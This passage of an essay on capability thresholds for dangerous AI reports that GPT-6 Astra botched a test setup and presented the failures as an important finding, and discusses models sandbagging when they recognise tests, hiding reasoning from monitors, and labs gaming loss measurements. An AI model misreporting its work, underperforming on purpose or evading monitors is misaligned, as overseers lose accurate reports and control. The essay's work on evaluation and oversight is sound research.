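Profit is easy to verify but only loosely related to what an AI can do. Competition can push prices down until even a very capable AI earns little, and a developer can spend its income on hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

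### Samples of paid work

Researchers can test ability directly by giving AI work that professionals have done and comparing the results. OpenAI's GDPval does this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts devised the tasks, which are mostly research and writing and take a professional about a day, and human graders make the comparison. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* compares GDPval with two similar benchmarks and finds that AI is closest to the top score on GDPval. GDPval is also limited in realism because each task is self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find the right file among hundreds or work out which of two managers' instructions is out of date. A model could therefore get top marks on GDPval and still be unable to hold any of the 44 jobs.

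The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects are worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

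When the index launched, the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder gives 16.1 percent). That is about 38 of 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would put the true rate between roughly 11 and 20 percent. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current rate is probably higher.

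Better tools account for some of the increase. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. An employer would also use the best tools available, but a regulator comparing two models would have to keep the tools the same.

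The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the human evaluators, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 8.3. A rule that took effect at 15 percent would have wrongly applied to both models. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are still weak at using such software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

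Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. The models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish others that would take a person hours. A labour-based threshold that used task length, as METR's measurements of coding agents do, would therefore be misleading for remote work more broadly.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

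In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every piece of work still needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

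*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

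A model with an average score of 82 percent may still be far from replacing an employee. If a task has 20 essential requirements and the model has an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each, it has only about a 2 percent chance of meeting them all.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 82 percent | 2 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent |
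| 99 percent | 82 percent |

Real mistakes cluster in the harder parts of a task, so the true chances are probably less extreme. Still, the number of tasks a company can hand over completely may stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, so it is a poor early warning. The average score gives earlier notice if the tasks stay the same. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average will increasingly understate how much of the staff's work AI can do.

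Forecasts can supplement the scores. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI a 5 percent chance of being able to turn supplied data into a publishable article by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by around the start of 2029. If AI passes a task much earlier than forecast, a regulator has reason to bring other plans forward.

### Why employment moves late

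AI's scores on tests of ability rise before employment changes, and the gap could be decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products. They argue that economic effects follow adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from them.

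Employment figures are also hard to interpret. If call centres cut staff, the cause could be chatbots, a weak economy or a move to a cheaper country. People who lose those jobs may find others at lower pay, and a count of people in work would not show the drop in pay.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that harm also requires adoption, a late signal may not matter much, because the harm would come late too. Their argument is strong for harms such as unfair automated decisions about benefits, which require many offices to use the system. It is weaker for weapons, which require only one malicious user, and for AI research, which requires only a developer that uses its own models.

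AI researchers are the people whose replacement could do most to speed up AI, but they are a tiny share of the labour market. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. If AI replaced all 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies (an invented figure) and they all stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about three thousandths of a percentage point, which is too little to detect.

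On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. A week later, Hong reported that no model could reliably do any of Epoch's tasks to an employee's standard. Both can be true if Anthropic's researchers still supply the judgement. A regulator who waited for AI to replace whole jobs would have missed the acceleration.

AI can also replace human labour without gaining a dangerous route to world impact. Separate programs for translation, driving, bookkeeping and answering telephones might together replace a large share of paid work, though none of them could design a weapon, carry out research or keep running without people. A labour-based definition counts the jobs replaced, regardless of which ones they are. Anthropic's threshold for replacing its own research staff avoids this problem by specifying the one kind of work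 that drives the mechanism the company is worried about.

### Unemployment before or after superintelligence

Mass unemployment could come too late to warn of superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, who thinks of AGI as AI that could found and run a company, expects it to come from a new kind of AI. He thinks LLMs will keep improving but have some permanent weaknesses compared with the human brain. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that very little research would be needed to turn a seemingly irrelevant version of the new AI into superintelligence.

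If he is right, the early version would be too weak to replace any workers, and the later version would arrive before most employers could use anything in between. Mass unemployment would come after superintelligence, if at all. LLMs might replace many workers in the meantime, but those losses would be little evidence of how close the new kind of AI was.

The order could be different if superintelligence grows out of LLMs, depending on whether research or adoption moves faster. If employers need ten years to adopt AI that can do most office work, and research takes 15 years to get from that AI to superintelligence, mass unemployment comes first. If the research takes only three years, superintelligence comes first. The second order seems more likely, because AI is now speeding up AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for slow adoption apply much more to ordinary employers than to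 AI companies.

### When states and markets no longer need people

The best case for labour-based definitions is that replacing human work may itself be a route to catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI ever rebels and no sudden jump in ability occurs. Their argument has six steps:

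1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue them more effectively than people do.
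5. The systems affect one another, so a company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

In the economy, the second and third steps depend on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and they earn most of it by working. Without those wages or enormous redistribution, companies have less reason to produce food and housing and more reason to produce what AI-run businesses buy.

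States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Suppose a state collects $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from companies. AI then makes the companies so profitable that they pay $400 billion, while workers still pay $80 billion. A mass refusal by workers to pay would have cost the state 80 percent of its revenue before the change, but only 17 percent after it. The workers are no poorer, but the government has much less reason to listen to them, and less reason to fear them if machines do the policing.

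Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway, a counterexample, earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it had democratic institutions before it found the oil, and its people still do most of the country's work. The comparison is therefore evidence of a tendency that good institutions can resist, at least while the state still needs its people in other ways.

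Culture is the third system. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an idea in circulation however much it harmed people.

Competition drives the process. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human administrators may fall behind its rivals. Each choice to hand over more work can be sensible for whoever makes it. A more capable version of Solver, which does as it is told and stops, would be enough for this to happen if most employers and governments used it. The AI would not need to seek power or choose its own research questions.

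Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI makes a growing share of the decisions that shape the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a simpler pathway that covers only absolute disempowerment. Widespread AI use leads to the loss of viable jobs, which leaves people unable to afford to survive. Monitoring only for poverty would miss relative disempowerment.

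Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, made one of the more extreme forecasts. He gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AGI, most probably after automated industries became able to sustain an economy without humans. On his account, replacing labour eventually leads to something like Cotra's self-sufficient AI population.

### Would people let it happen?

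Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to check another can move the problem instead of solving it. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on its payments, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Companies can also use their influence over the state to make matters worse, as tobacco companies did for decades.

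Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out conflict. He writes that the argument's feedback loops all reinforce the danger. He compares public expectations of AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless may likewise organise against it, and large disruptions could begin before the technology is ready.

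The criticism goes a little too far, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They expect resistance to get harder as AI improves surveillance, weakens unions' bargaining power and makes it easier to influence opinion. The two sides differ mainly on timing. Workers have the most power while employers and states still need them, so a revolt could change the outcome if it came early, but probably not after AI had taken over policing. Jedlička's objection makes the gradual loss of human influence less certain, but it also gives a reason to want early evidence of that loss, because people need to know when to act.

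Ownership might also protect people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians attend closely to their interests because they vote and hold much of the wealth. This is good evidence that a group can keep its influence without working, but weaker evidence that a whole population could, since pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

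Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that people stop being needed. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising and controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to tending machines. METR calls the effect on jobs and wages contested, and considers it a crucial question whether demand for human labour can survive an abundant supply of AI workers. If people keep these supervisory jobs and have real authority in them, the argument fails at its third step. If they only approve what AI proposes, because checking it properly would be too slow, they might lose their influence even while keeping their wages.

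### Early evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each system:

- for the economy, the shares of output that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision;
- for culture, the share of widely read or watched material that AI produces, and how many people have close relationships with AI;
- for politics, the complexity of new laws, the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces, and how far elections and other democratic methods still change what governments do.

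Labour's share of output is the easiest measure to track. Kulveit and colleagues note that it stayed near 60 percent in the US for over a century. A lasting fall would be consistent with AI replacing workers, but high profits from building data centres could also lower the share, even if AI replaced nobody.

Rising wages could mislead a government that took them as a sign of safety. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the early part of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. As long as some tasks still need a person, cheap automation of everything else makes that person's work more valuable. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, too many people compete for the few that remain.

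More convincing evidence would link losing work to losing influence. Researchers could test whether governments become less responsive to voters in countries or regions where wage taxes supply a shrinking share of public revenue, compared with those where the share is not shrinking. Finding no difference after a large fall in that share would count against the theory. Such a study would need years of data and would have to separate the effect of AI from other influences on government behaviour.

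A government could act sooner by using figures it already collects. For instance, it could commit to taxing AI revenue more heavily, or to keeping people in command of its police, once taxes on wages supply less than a set share of its income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be stopgaps. The more such measures cost, the more companies gain by avoiding them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind countries that do not. The government would also have to commit early, while it still depends on the people it is promising to protect.

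## Test scores and prediction loss

Wages and public revenue may take years to reflect what AI can do, but a developer can start testing a new model as soon as training ends. To turn a score into a threshold, someone must choose a test, fix the testing conditions, pick a number and decide what duty applies at that score. The test's scale doesn't show where danger begins, so the choice of number needs a reason from outside the test.

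### Three ways to score a model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, it relies on item response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

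1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

When a model's capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D*, the model should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73 percent, and one ten points below it 27 percent. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so no model has to be run on every benchmark.

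Claude Fable 5.2 set the record with a score of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists November 2025's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites a growth rate for the record of 16.6 points a year, based on Epoch's method. At that rate, the interval covers about five months of progress.

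A rule would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, warns that scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours.

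In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of the task. A hypothetical model with an eight-hour horizon would then perform as follows.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 5 minutes |
| 80 percent | 2 hours |
| 50 percent | 8 hours |
| 1 percent | 792 hours, or about 20 working weeks |

Which row matters depends on the causal route. A thief who can attack a thousand companies without getting caught may accept a success rate of 1 percent. An AI trying to hide its plans from its developer for months needs to be far more reliable, so its horizon at a 50 percent success rate would make it look more dangerous than it is.

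The horizon also mixes several abilities. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 essay, argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, and its long ones to need specialised knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore lengthen its horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at staying on task for hours.

The ten-domain battery on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The domains come from a psychological theory of human intelligence and carry equal weight. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be severely limited by something like amnesia.

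They also define several dangerous kinds of AI separately. One can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another can carry out the whole cycle of AI research with no human input. These kinds are defined by their causal route to world impact, and a system's percentage score does not determine whether it meets the definitions.

### When a test runs out

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

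An index has no fixed ceiling as long as its makers can keep adding harder tests, but the easy tests soon stop distinguishing the most capable models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 170 and 174 should score 99.3 and 99.6 percent, a difference too small to measure reliably. Comparisons between the most capable models therefore depend on the few hardest benchmarks, and a rule that applied at a capability of 180 would depend on tests that may not exist yet.

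The time horizon has a similar limit. METR cannot reliably measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks, so its addition of much longer tasks in November 2026 mattered. Timing people on longer tasks also takes longer. The battery in *A Definition of AGI* has a ceiling by design. A system that just matches a well-educated adult in every domain and one that far exceeds the best human scientists would both score 100 percent, so the score is a poor basis for a limit on superintelligence.

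Even measures that have not saturated can give different results. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling counts as an equal step and steady doubling does not look like an acceleration. A regulator estimating lead time would get a different answer from each measure, and neither answer would be wrong.

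### Loss and perplexity

Training loss is an older measure that has stayed useful longer than most benchmarks. A large language model goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward it for results such as a correct solution to a problem. Pretraining loss measures progress in only the first stage.

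To measure it, developers show the raw model some text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the cross-entropy loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is e^*L*. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.2. The model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

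OpenAI's published losses include values of about 0.99 and 0.76, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Between these two losses, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token rises from 37 to 47 percent. This may seem a modest improvement for several years of work because early models already predicted the easy tokens well, such as a closing bracket in a line of code. The tokens left to improve on include those that are hard to predict without understanding what the program does.

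### Pachocki's shared limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He theorizes that the many techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a vast amount of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

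In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, Kahn (2026) describes the proposal as at least partly a response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days earlier. Concern was already high because METR had estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

Pachocki published losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

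That change greatly reduces the warning a limit would give. Suppose developers agreed on an early-warning threshold at 0.74 and a firm limit at 0.70. The time between them would be about three months at the new rate, compared with almost two years at the old rate.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Meanwhile, developers could still improve their models in other ways.

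Loss is only loosely linked to particular abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But researchers found out which abilities came with which loss only after training the models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this. Setting a limit at 0.70 would therefore mean guessing what a model with that loss could do.

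*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: developers' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown. The last difficulty arises because some text, such as a random password, is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removes 47 percent of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 23 percent.

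One reason losses differ between developers is that they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good predictors read the same 1,000 characters, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the text add up to 225 for each. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.225 for both. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the change could account for some of the flat stretch before 2026, but the steep fall since then would still need another explanation.

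A shared test set would solve most of the remaining problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The set would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it could lower its measured loss without improving its model. Developers trying to impress customers or investors would have a reason to do this, though developers under a cap would not.

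### Altman and Brockman on staying in control

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the proposal on 30 November. Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

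Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not choose a number, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. Their measure also doesn't match their goal, because OpenAI's curve compares models with one another, not with people.

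Lower prediction loss could lead to harm by weakening monitoring, a causal route that a score alone does not identify. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) explained that OpenAI relied mainly on reading a model's written reasoning to check whether training had given it the intended values. He said this was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written reasoning. If so, lower loss allows a model to plan more without leaving a record, and a model with harmful aims could get further before anyone noticed. That is a reason to limit how far loss in particular falls, whatever a model scores on mathematics exams.

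### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He wanted to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit.

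His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses all lie between 0.902 and 0.904, so pretraining can hardly explain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

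Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI for most of that time.

Kaplan also pointed out that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. If Anthropic reported 0.80 and OpenAI 0.76, nobody could tell from those numbers which company had the better predictor.

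He also worried about how companies would respond to a cap. They might pretrain smaller models and rely more on RL, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica notes that they could also spend the delay looking for better ways to train.

One of the main disputes is whether a shift towards RL would make AI more dangerous. The models that gained most from RL did so largely by learning to reason in writing before they answer. People can read that reasoning, so an ability gained this way may be easier to monitor than the same ability gained through pretraining. If so, pushing developers towards RL would be a benefit of the cap. But Pachocki himself warned that a model trained to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its apparently good intentions to fit the goal. He also said that models were getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, which makes it less useful for monitoring.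 The argument depends on how long written reasoning stays trustworthy under heavier RL, and nobody has shown that it would stay trustworthy through a long pause in pretraining.

The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity. According to Faisal, Kaplan wanted a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. Kaplan's objection rules out a limit based on loss alone, but loss could still be useful as one of several triggers, especially because a developer can measure it before spending anything on RL.

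### How much a cap would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much AI progress would remain if pretraining loss stopped falling. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. The release date captures improvements that do not depend on lower loss.

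At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. This partly answers the criticism of OpenAI's curve that newer models may do better on code because developers now train more heavily on it.

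If the result applied to the leading companies, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range from 16 to 34. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, because companies would probably move researchers and computing power from pretraining to other methods. He is also unsure whether results from open models apply to the strongest private ones. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for such a simple rule, but a company could keep approaching a dangerous ability under the cap.

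Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think RL alone could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build even more capable AI despite the cap. If they are right, the cap would only delay the research route.

They also worry that capability could rise very quickly once a cap is loosened or one company breaks it, because researchers would have kept discovering better pretraining methods without using them in the largest models. Thieves could also pass those methods to a developer that never accepted the cap. Suppose capability would have risen by 14 points in a year, and the cap holds the rise to 7. If the unused methods then recover the missing 7 points in two months, on top of ordinary progress, safety researchers have gained time during the year but face unusually fast progress afterwards.

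Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, although they would prefer limits that also slow the search for better algorithms. Time gained early is valuable even if some of the lost progress is recovered later, and a first agreed standard could be improved. Their support assumes a competent adjudicator, and Pachocki did not name one.

### Gaming, effort and test recognition

Companies have usually wanted high benchmark scores, so the main worry has been that they train for the test. A limit on scores reverses this incentive, because a company that wants to continue development has reason to make its model look less capable.

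A company can easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model much less capable. Ivanov and Larsen et al. both use the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on text containing a Z, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A company could make the manipulation less obvious by giving tokens that contain a Z a tiny probability instead of zero. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, they add about 0.1 to its average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.86.

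An auditor could catch this by checking the loss on each token and finding that nearly all the extra error came from one letter. Other cases are less clear, because a company might have an honest reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, even though doing so raises its measured loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to recover hidden abilities.

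Scores on ordinary tests also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a task in 10 percent of attempts and a computer can recognise a correct answer. One attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, while 22 independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Better tools or a larger budget can have a similar effect. A company could therefore stay below a threshold by testing its model with few attempts and poor tools, and still report its results truthfully. To prevent this, a rule has to specify the testing effort, preferably at the level a determined criminal could manage.

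A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. It could do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions, or follow rules it would otherwise break. Evaluators can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but that check weakens as models do more thinking without writing it down. Pretraining loss is probably less exposed to the problem, because evaluators only measure the probabilities a raw model gives to a fixed text, and the model does not have to choose an action or cooperate. This is an advantage over the ECI and the time horizon, which both depend on a finished model performing as well as it can.

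Even a well-run test doesn't show how a score leads to harm. Pachocki wrote in September that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, even if it doesn't match them in all. He added that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. An index of easily measured abilities could rise quickly while judgement, which is harder to measure, lagged behind. It could also barely move when judgement suddenly improved.

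### Calibrating a score against a route

A defender of score-based definitions can reply that a score can help predict harm without explaining how the harm happens. Doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes, even though a reading is not itself an injury, because long studies have linked the two. Similarly, researchers could estimate how likely models with different scores are to complete a dangerous route, and set the threshold where that chance becomes unacceptable. Developers could then run the cheap scored test every week and save the expensive test of the route itself for models near the threshold.

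Evaluators first need a trial of the whole route to world impact, or of a harmless substitute that is about equally hard, because another quiz would only relate one test score to another. For AI research, the trial might test whether a model can run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Evaluators would run the trial on models with a wide range of test scores and fit a curve relating score to success rate.

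Small trials leave wide uncertainty about low success rates, where a regulator most needs precision. A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, evaluators would need about 300 failed attempts in a row. If an expert needs a day to grade each attempt, grading one model would take more than a year of work.

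The models used to fit the curve also have to differ in how their developers trained them. A curve based only on models like GPT-4o would link a loss of 0.90 to weak performance and then badly underestimate o3. Adding a second variable helps, as in Ivanov's formula, which accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores among his 19 models. But that formula predicts a general score, and the relationship with a particular harm could be much weaker. Rover, the imagined system that picks its own research questions, scored only 62 and would fall far from any curve fitted to systems like Solver.

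Researchers also cannot calibrate a threshold directly on models that do not exist yet. Until a model completes the route, they have to extend the curve beyond their data. They can place the threshold more accurately once a model does complete it, but by then the dangerous ability has already arrived. The practical answer is to set an early-warning threshold well below the estimated level and repeat the trial whenever a new training method or better tools appear.

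To test whether loss is relevant to the monitoring route, researchers could measure how much of a forbidden task each model completes without writing down any reasoning, and how often a monitor catches it. If undetected success rose steadily as loss fell, across companies and training methods, there would be a definite safety reason for a limit on loss. If models with the same loss differed greatly in undetected success, regulators would do better to use the monitoring test itself.

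Calibration is easier for some routes than others. Evaluators can let a model attempt every step of taking over a simulated company network, but they can't let one help release a real pathogen.

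## Company thresholds for cyberattack

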